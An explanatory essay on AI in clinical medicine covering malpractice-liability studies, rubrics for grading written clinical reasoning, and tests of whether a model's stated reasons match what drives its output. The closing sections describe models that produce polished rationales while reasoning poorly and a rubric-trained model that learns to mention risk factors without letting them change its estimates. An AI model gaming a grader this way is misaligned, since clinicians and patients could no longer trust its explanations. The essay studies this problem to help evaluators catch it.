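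It describes the German physicians less well. They rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it, so a simpler rule of following the AI fits their answers about equally well. With only 248 physicians, the study can't rule out either explanation. If court experts did judge doctors by whether they followed the AI, an AI recommendation could protect a doctor who departed from accepted practice for no other reason.

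The finding that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were "equivalent" is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers treated two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points for the Americans. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point gap between Americans' ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice, which the researchers treat as an important result.

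All the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally considered even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. But most mock jurors in the radiology studies sided against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI. Participants in the dose study were answering a different question about a different kind of decision, and people may find it easier to forgive a choice between two treatments than a missed bleed.

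### How far the results apply to real trials

Cheng and Shroff point out that participants in the *NEJM AI* study had fewer details than real jurors would. At a trial, experts for each side would argue about whether the bleed was visible, and jurors would discuss the case before voting. Either could make the AI's flag seem less important, but the flag could also seem more important if the patient's lawyer kept returning to it. The studies are also a poor guide to English cases, which a judge decides alone using the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests.

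The German physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may have lacked the experience of court-appointed experts. Both they and the laypeople answered in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed now that many more people use AI. However, American laypeople responded much as they had in 2020.

Because most claims settle, these results may matter most outside the courtroom. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, thinks the results could help a hospital decide whether to settle, or whether to have its radiologists read scans twice. Lawyers who expect a jury to punish a doctor for contradicting AI will ask for larger settlements, even if real juries would be more forgiving.

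### The incentive to agree or to order more tests

In all of these studies, the patient had been harmed. That is realistic for a lawsuit, but it leaves out cases where a doctor was right to reject the AI's advice. If half of a program's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who sees 100 flagged scans should dismiss about 50 of them. Nobody will sue her over those, but if she also dismisses one correct flag, a jury will hear about that one and see that the AI was right.

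The radiologist can protect herself by asking for another scan whenever the AI disagrees with her. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein warns that this kind of defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients anxious. It could do more damage in the stroke case, where the patient might not get t-PA in time, or at all, if the radiologist deferred to a false alarm about bleeding.

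Deferring to a mistaken AI can also lead radiologists to make errors they had avoided without it, which Bernstein told AJMC his team had found. In the 2025 experiment, agreeing with an AI that also missed the abnormality didn't clearly protect the radiologist unless participants knew how rarely the AI missed one. The legally safest course for a doctor is therefore to follow every warning but not rely on every reassurance. A cautious doctor would do roughly the same, but would also consider how likely each warning was to be right.

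Hospitals can strengthen the incentive to follow AI. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen, China, whose policy holds clinicians liable for any harm that results when they override a correct AI recommendation. Unlike negligence law, this rule depends on whether the AI was correct, which the clinician may learn only afterwards.

In other research cited by Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins University researchers reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people believe the doctor controls how the technology is used. The AMA's proposed liability shield would move some responsibility from doctors to developers and hospitals.

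### Whether a written reason would protect the doctor

None of these experiments varied the doctor's stated reasons, so they did not test whether a written rationale for overriding AI protects a doctor. Bernstein's group varied the AI's result, its error rate and the number of readings, and Tacconelli and colleagues varied the AI's advice and the doctor's decision. According to AJMC, Bernstein and Sheppard stressed careful documentation when they discussed the double-reading study, but this was their advice rather than a finding of the study.

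The results give some grounds for keeping records. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and a real jury could know this only if someone had recorded it. A time-stamped preliminary report would be better evidence than the radiologist's memory. Before a lawyer could present the AI's error rate to a jury, the hospital would also need to know what that rate was at the time for that type of scan.

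Jurors' responses to the reasons themselves are harder to predict. Suppose an AI flagged a bright area on a scan, and a radiologist dismissed the flag, writing that the area was a harmless calcium deposit, unchanged from a scan a year earlier. Jurors might respect her for checking. But the note would also prove that she had seen the warning, and her reason would be wrong if the area was a bleed. One doctor Mansi and Riedl interviewed feared that a lawyer could use a recorded rejection against a doctor in this way.

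Researchers could test whether explaining a disagreement with AI protects doctors better than only recording it by showing mock jurors the same missed bleed with one of three notes. The first would say only "no bleed", the second would add "AI flag reviewed, disagree", and the third would attribute the flag to a calcium deposit and cite the earlier scan. If only the third note helped, doctors would have a reason to explain their disagreement. If the second and third helped equally, a stock phrase would protect a doctor as well as an explanation would, and hospitals could add the phrase to their templates.

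## Turning the three norms into tests of AI reasoning

A hospital choosing an AI system would still need to tell a sound rationale from a padded one, even if a stock phrase satisfied jurors. Medical educators have long scored trainees' written reasoning, and researchers now score language models in the same way. These scores cover only part of what patients, courts and colleagues need.

### How educators score a written rationale

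Several of the studies use a rubric called R-IDEA. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, by Schaye, Miller and colleagues, describes how four physicians in New York built it to give trainees feedback on their hospital admission notes. They started from an older rubric, IDEA, which lacked detailed scoring instructions, and tested the new version on 252 notes by 30 trainees.

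| Part of the rationale | How it earns points | Trainees' average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms | 3.37 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | Two points for an explicit list in order of likelihood, one if the list or the order is only implied | 0.99 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | One point for one supporting finding, two for two or more | 0.88 |
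| Alternatives explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 0.49 |

Notes with a total score of 6 or more count as high quality, and 53 percent met that mark. The physicians set this pass mark partly by the share of trainees they were willing to fail, so it is not a threshold for safe care.

Three of the rubric's designers scored the same 50 notes and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). Raters who had not helped design the rubric might agree less. The three designers read only the assessment and plan, not the rest of the chart, and did not judge whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues expect a supervisor to check the accuracy too.

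By these rules, the short note about the woman with chest pain would score 1 or 2 and the longer one 9 or 10. But the longer note would score just as well if the doctor had invented the findings in it.

### How language models score

The first prominent comparison of AI with doctors dates from 2024. BIDMC's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), a Boston hospital's account of its own research, describes a study in which 21 attending (fully trained) physicians and 18 residents each worked through one of 20 cases in four stages, and GPT-4 worked through all 20. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) gives median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the attendings and 8 for the residents.

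Residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but made the fewest reasoning errors. MDedge reports that 2.8 percent of their responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5 percent for attending physicians and 13.8 percent for GPT-4.

*Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a small study from the same year, found a narrower gap. Ten residents had a median score of 7.0 on rheumatology cases. GPT-4 scored 7.5 without special training, a difference that could be due to chance, and 8.5 with it.

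*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, on the same 20 cases. It got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. However, o1-preview was not significantly better than the others at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

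*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, explains that the physicians' results came from the 2024 study, so the raters may not have marked everyone equally strictly. Part of the gap may also reflect effort, because a doctor who thinks two findings too obvious to mention loses points, while a model can easily write out everything. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's online letter about the preprint, argues that a different result, the model's 55-point lead over physicians on questions about managing patients, can't be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority.

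The newest scores come from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each test result before seeing it. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent for diagnosis, differential and treatment combined, and the average was 56 percent. Yet the full written reasoning of 17 of the models averaged 8.22 out of 10 on an adapted R-IDEA, and 91 percent of those scores reached the pass mark.

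Models with higher rubric scores for reasoning tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, although the abstract describes the two as "decorrelated". But a high rubric score did not guarantee accuracy. gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.90 on the rubric and only 56 percent on the cases. The models' biggest failing was requesting too little information. In the last round they requested only 26 percent of what was available, down from 57 percent in the first two. A rubric can easily miss this failing, because a rationale can be well reasoned from the facts it contains without revealing that the model never requested the decisive test.

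No physicians took this test. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the R-IDEA scores, 50 of which were checked by hand. Two of the three highest-scoring models came from the grader's developer, which may be a coincidence.

Language models can also grade very differently from humans. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, educators gave 40 transcripts of medical interviews an average score of 5.18, while Gemini 3.0 Pro gave them 4.09 and GPT-5.2 Thinking 3.68. A pass mark that doctors set for doctors may therefore represent a different standard when a model does the grading. One remedy is to build the grader from human ratings, as *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes for two parts of R-IDEA, using 1,150 residents' notes from two institutions.

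### What existing rubrics leave out

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a survey revised in October 2026, reviews educators' rubrics, benchmarks for clinical language models, and general research on grading long answers. It divides clinical reasoning into six dimensions and concludes that no single tool covers them all.

| Dimension | What existing tools measure | What is missing |
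|---|---|---|
| Summarising the problem | The quality of the summary in a note | Evidence that the scores are reliable for AI output |
| Diagnosis and management | Agreement with reference reasoning or doctors' criteria | Whether the stated reasons produced the answer |
| Change over time | Whether events are in order and trends are right | Whether a later record replaces an earlier one or adds to it |
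| Counterfactuals | Whether the diagnosis changes when one decisive fact does | Tests on long records and in more than one specialty |
| Uncertainty | Whether a "possible" finding stays "possible" | Tests in which the right level of doubt changes as records accumulate |
| Faithfulness | Whether deleting a step changes the answer to an exam question | Tests on free text and long records |

The survey also explains how a high total score can hide dangerous omissions. It cites a study by Samiha Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80 to 90 percent of the low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the safety-critical ones. The survey therefore recommends capping the score of any answer that omits a critical item, so that points earned elsewhere can't make up for the omission.

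Its warning about agreement between graders is just as practical. Two graders who each pass 90 percent of rationales at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so anyone who reports agreement should correct it for chance.

The survey treats faithfulness as a separate experiment because scoring the text of a rationale can't establish it. A grader can see that a rationale mentions the contraceptive pill, but must rerun the model on a changed record to test whether the pill affected the answer. Even a changed answer doesn't prove that the original explanation was faithful, since the model may have used the fact in a way it didn't describe.

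The survey had only one reviewer and no complete search log, so it may have missed relevant work. It identifies only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tests whether deleting reasons changes the answer, but Bolla and colleagues published another in September.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, who wrote the survey, have since proposed their own rubric in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). Clinicians would score a response from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. A separate flag marks any safety-critical error. The rubric covers "expressed" reasoning, meaning what the response shows, and they don't treat a score as evidence of the model's internal process. Nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use it.

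### Grading the questions a model asks

A benchmark can also grade what happens before the diagnosis. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online consultation, from the first question to the patient's queries about a prescription, and scores it on 22 measures. It breaks each case into small facts, such as "fever for 3 days", and the simulated patient reveals a fact only if the model asks the right kind of question.

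For every diagnosis, the researchers used past cases, guidelines and clinician review to compile up to 12 facts that a doctor would normally need to confirm it or rule it out. The benchmark gives the model a higher score for collecting these facts early and asking few irrelevant questions. The model loses points if it asks about two topics in the opposite order to the one doctors followed at least 80 percent of the time in a set of 35,792 real consultations.

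If the woman with chest pain consulted such a model, the list for a clot might include the pill, recent surgery and a swollen leg. A model that diagnosed a muscle strain without asking about any of them would score poorly on this measure even if the diagnosis was right. Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models and found many consultations that reached a correct diagnosis with incomplete or inefficient questioning.

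This comes close to what a court examines, because a doctor who never asked about risk factors can't claim to have weighed them. It shares a weakness with the *Bolam* test, since the expected order is whatever order most doctors follow. The simulator deflects questions outside the 100 types it learned, so a model gets no credit for an unusual question that an expert would admire. A model can also ask about the pill, be told "yes" and ignore the answer.

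### Checking whether a diagnosis rests on critical symptoms

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) addresses that last problem for small classifiers. It starts from critical symptoms, which are findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis, and then calculates whether the classifier relies on the same findings.

The calculation uses abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts about a patient that guarantees the classifier's output, whatever the other facts are. Suppose a program recommends a scan whenever at least two of three facts are true: a swollen calf, a fast pulse and use of the pill. For a patient with all three, there are three such sets:

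- swollen calf and fast pulse
- swollen calf and pill
- fast pulse and pill

Suppose also that the hospital's doctors would scan anyone with chest pain and a newly swollen calf. Under Sonna and Grastien's strict criterion, every set of findings sufficient to produce the program's advice must include the swollen calf. The program fails because the pulse and the pill alone would have produced the same advice. Under their relaxed criterion, one set that includes the swollen calf is enough, so the program passes. A worse problem is that the program would not recommend a scan for a patient with only a swollen calf.

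The relaxed criterion seems fairer, since a doctor is unlikely to object to a patient having a second good reason for a scan. But a program can also meet it when it could have reached the same result from something irrelevant, such as the hospital's postcode.

Unlike SHAP values, these sets come with a guarantee. They would distinguish a program that needs both the pulse and the pill from one that reacts to either one alone.

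The experiments are less convincing than the method. Clinicians didn't supply the critical symptoms, so Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis. On breast cancer data, all three classifiers gave the expected diagnosis in every critical case, but even the best met the strict criterion in only about 14 percent of them. The 357 cases they count as positive match the number of benign tumours in that public dataset, so the labels may be reversed. The method handles only short lists of yes-or-no facts and positive diagnoses, so it can't yet test a language model that reads a whole record and rules out a clot.

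### A test for each norm

The table below combines the legal rules, rubrics and experiments into one test for each norm. No court, regulator or professional body has adopted these tests as a standard.

| Norm | What the rationale must do | Test | A rationale that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Give the patient, truthfully and in words she can follow, the remaining risk, her options and the reasons for the advice | Clinicians check that the important facts are present and true. People like the patient then read it and explain the risk and the options in their own words | "Your tests are reassuring and you can go home." It gives no risk and doesn't mention a scan |
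| Standard of care | Justify the decision from the recorded facts, in a way that responsible clinicians would accept | Specialists who don't know the outcome compare it with the record and a list of findings and dangerous conditions it must address. One critical omission fails it, whatever its total score | "The ribs are tender, so this is not a clot." Tenderness doesn't exclude one |
| Collaboration | Let a colleague check the findings, see what was ruled out and why, and know what should change the conclusion | Testers change each cited finding, run the model several times and see whether its output changes as the rationale implies. Doctors then try to find errors planted in other rationales | "Low risk because her oxygen level is normal", from a model whose estimate stays the same when the level falls |

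Only the third test measures faithfulness directly, because it checks whether a colleague can use the stated reasons to predict what would change the model's output. The FDA's independent-review criterion overlaps with this test, but developers can meet the criterion without running such an experiment.

Some of the tests are also harder to run than others. A developer can rerun a model thousands of times overnight, but the other tests need specialists, patients or practising doctors. A hospital could reasonably expect the developer to run those tests on a sample of cases before the hospital buys the system, and again after a major update.

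### A rationale that omits the pill

Suppose a language model reads the woman's full record, which includes her contraceptive pill, and writes this:

> A 34-year-old woman has had sharp, pleuritic right-sided chest pain for one day after moving furniture. Muscle strain is most likely, given the exertion and the tenderness over her ribs. Pneumonia is unlikely without fever, cough or chest signs. Pulmonary embolism is unlikely because she has had no previous clot, surgery or cancer, her legs are normal, her oxygen saturation is 98%, her Wells score is 1.5 and her D-dimer is negative. She has no other risk factors for clotting. No scan is needed.

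This would score at least 9 out of 10 on R-IDEA. Omitting the pill could lose it the point for key risk factors, though a lenient rater might still award it for mentioning surgery and cancer. The Wells score is correct because it doesn't include the pill. But the sentence about other risk factors is false. If the omission lowered the starting estimate from 15 to 5 percent, the same negative D-dimer would give an estimated risk of about 0.7 percent instead of 2 percent.

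The rubric by Jiang and colleagues would do better, provided that a clinician had prepared criteria for this case and decided beforehand that the pill mattered. The false sentence should lower the accuracy score. The completeness score would be no more than 2 out of 5 if the criteria listed the pill as critical, but perhaps 3 if they listed it as a supporting detail.

Each of the three tests would catch a different part of the problem. The woman might fully understand a plain version and still base her decision on a risk that was too low, so the consent test begins by checking the facts. That version should also mention the scan as an option. Specialists with the right list would fail the rationale at once. They might still defend the decision to send her home, because the cardiology guideline accepts a negative D-dimer at either starting estimate.

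The collaboration test would show what kind of mistake the model had made. Testers would delete the pill from the record and run the model again several times. If its risk estimate didn't change, the model had probably ignored the pill, so the rationale was a fairly accurate account of poor reasoning. If the estimate fell, the model had used the pill and then written that there were no other risk factors. The rationale would be identical in both cases, so testers would need the result to tell whether the model needs better medical judgment or more faithful explanations.

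### Where the norms conflict

The patient and the colleague need different texts. A colleague will understand "pleuritic" and "Wells score 1.5", but the patient needs something like "There is about a 2 in 100 chance of a blood clot in your lung. A scan could look for one, but it involves radiation." Jiang and colleagues score communication for the audience named in the task, so the same paragraph could score well for a doctor and badly for a patient.

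A model can easily write both a detailed and a plain version of its reasoning, but someone has to check that they agree. The patients in the study by Vanka and colleagues wanted their notes to match what the doctor had told them, and a model that writes the two versions separately may give different reasons in each. It would be safer to write the plain version from the detailed one, then compare the few claims that affect the patient's choice: the risk, the options and when to come back. For example, the plain version can leave out the Wells score but should still mention the possibility of a clot.

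Candour about doubt conflicts with legal caution. A developer worried about lawsuits could have its model write "a clot cannot be excluded" for every patient with chest pain. That would be true of all 695 patients with a negative D-dimer in the worked case, but it wouldn't help any of them decide whether to have a scan. Doctors face the same temptation, as the specialist who wrote "low suspicion for lupus" explained. Overstating certainty is also common. The rubric survey cites a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic doubt less than half the time. They sometimes presented possible findings as definite and sometimes hedged definite ones.

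Doubt is easier to check when a program states it as a number than when it writes "cannot be excluded," which nobody can compare with a count of outcomes. If a program tells 695 patients that their risk of a clot is about 2 percent, around 15 of them should turn out to have one. If 40 do, the program has been understating the risk, and if none do, it has probably been overstating it.

A numerical estimate also leaves the doctor more exposed legally. Once the record contains a 2 percent risk, she can't say she was unaware of it, and under the reasonable-patient test she may have to tell the patient. A hospital that wants explicit estimates will therefore have to support doctors who act reasonably on them. Otherwise, doctors will prefer software that gives vaguer ones.

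### Training a model to pass

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it, by rewarding the responses that score highest. A model rewarded for mentioning risk factors will learn to mention them. It might write "she takes a combined pill, which raises the risk of a clot" for every patient on the pill without changing its risk estimates. Its rationales would then seem more plausible without reflecting any better how it reached those estimates.

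Such training could still help, because a doctor who had overlooked the pill would see it in the text. Patients and courts could benefit too, if the statements were true and supported the decision.

A thin or muddled rationale now gives a doctor some reason to doubt the diagnosis that comes with it. If training polished every rationale, wrong diagnoses would look as well argued as right ones, and readers would lose that warning sign. Braitsch and colleagues' results suggest that this has partly happened already, since nine in ten pieces of reasoning passed the rubric while the models scored little more than half marks on the cases. The rubric survey describes similar research on expert writing in nine fields, where covering more checklist items was only weakly related to accuracy.

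None of these studies trained a model on a rubric and then measured faithfulness, so the size of the risk is unknown. Training a model to describe itself accurately may not solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own answers. Training by reward improved their predictions, but the improvements were not consistent evidence that the models had special access to their own internal processes.

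Developers could instead reward a model when its output changes in the way its stated reasons imply. This is a better target because it depends on what the model does as well as on what it writes. But a model could still learn to overreact to any finding it had cited, and sharply raise its estimate of the woman's risk after a trivial drop in oxygen. Developers would therefore also have to check the estimates against patients' outcomes. Outside testers would need cases and altered findings that the developers had never used in training.
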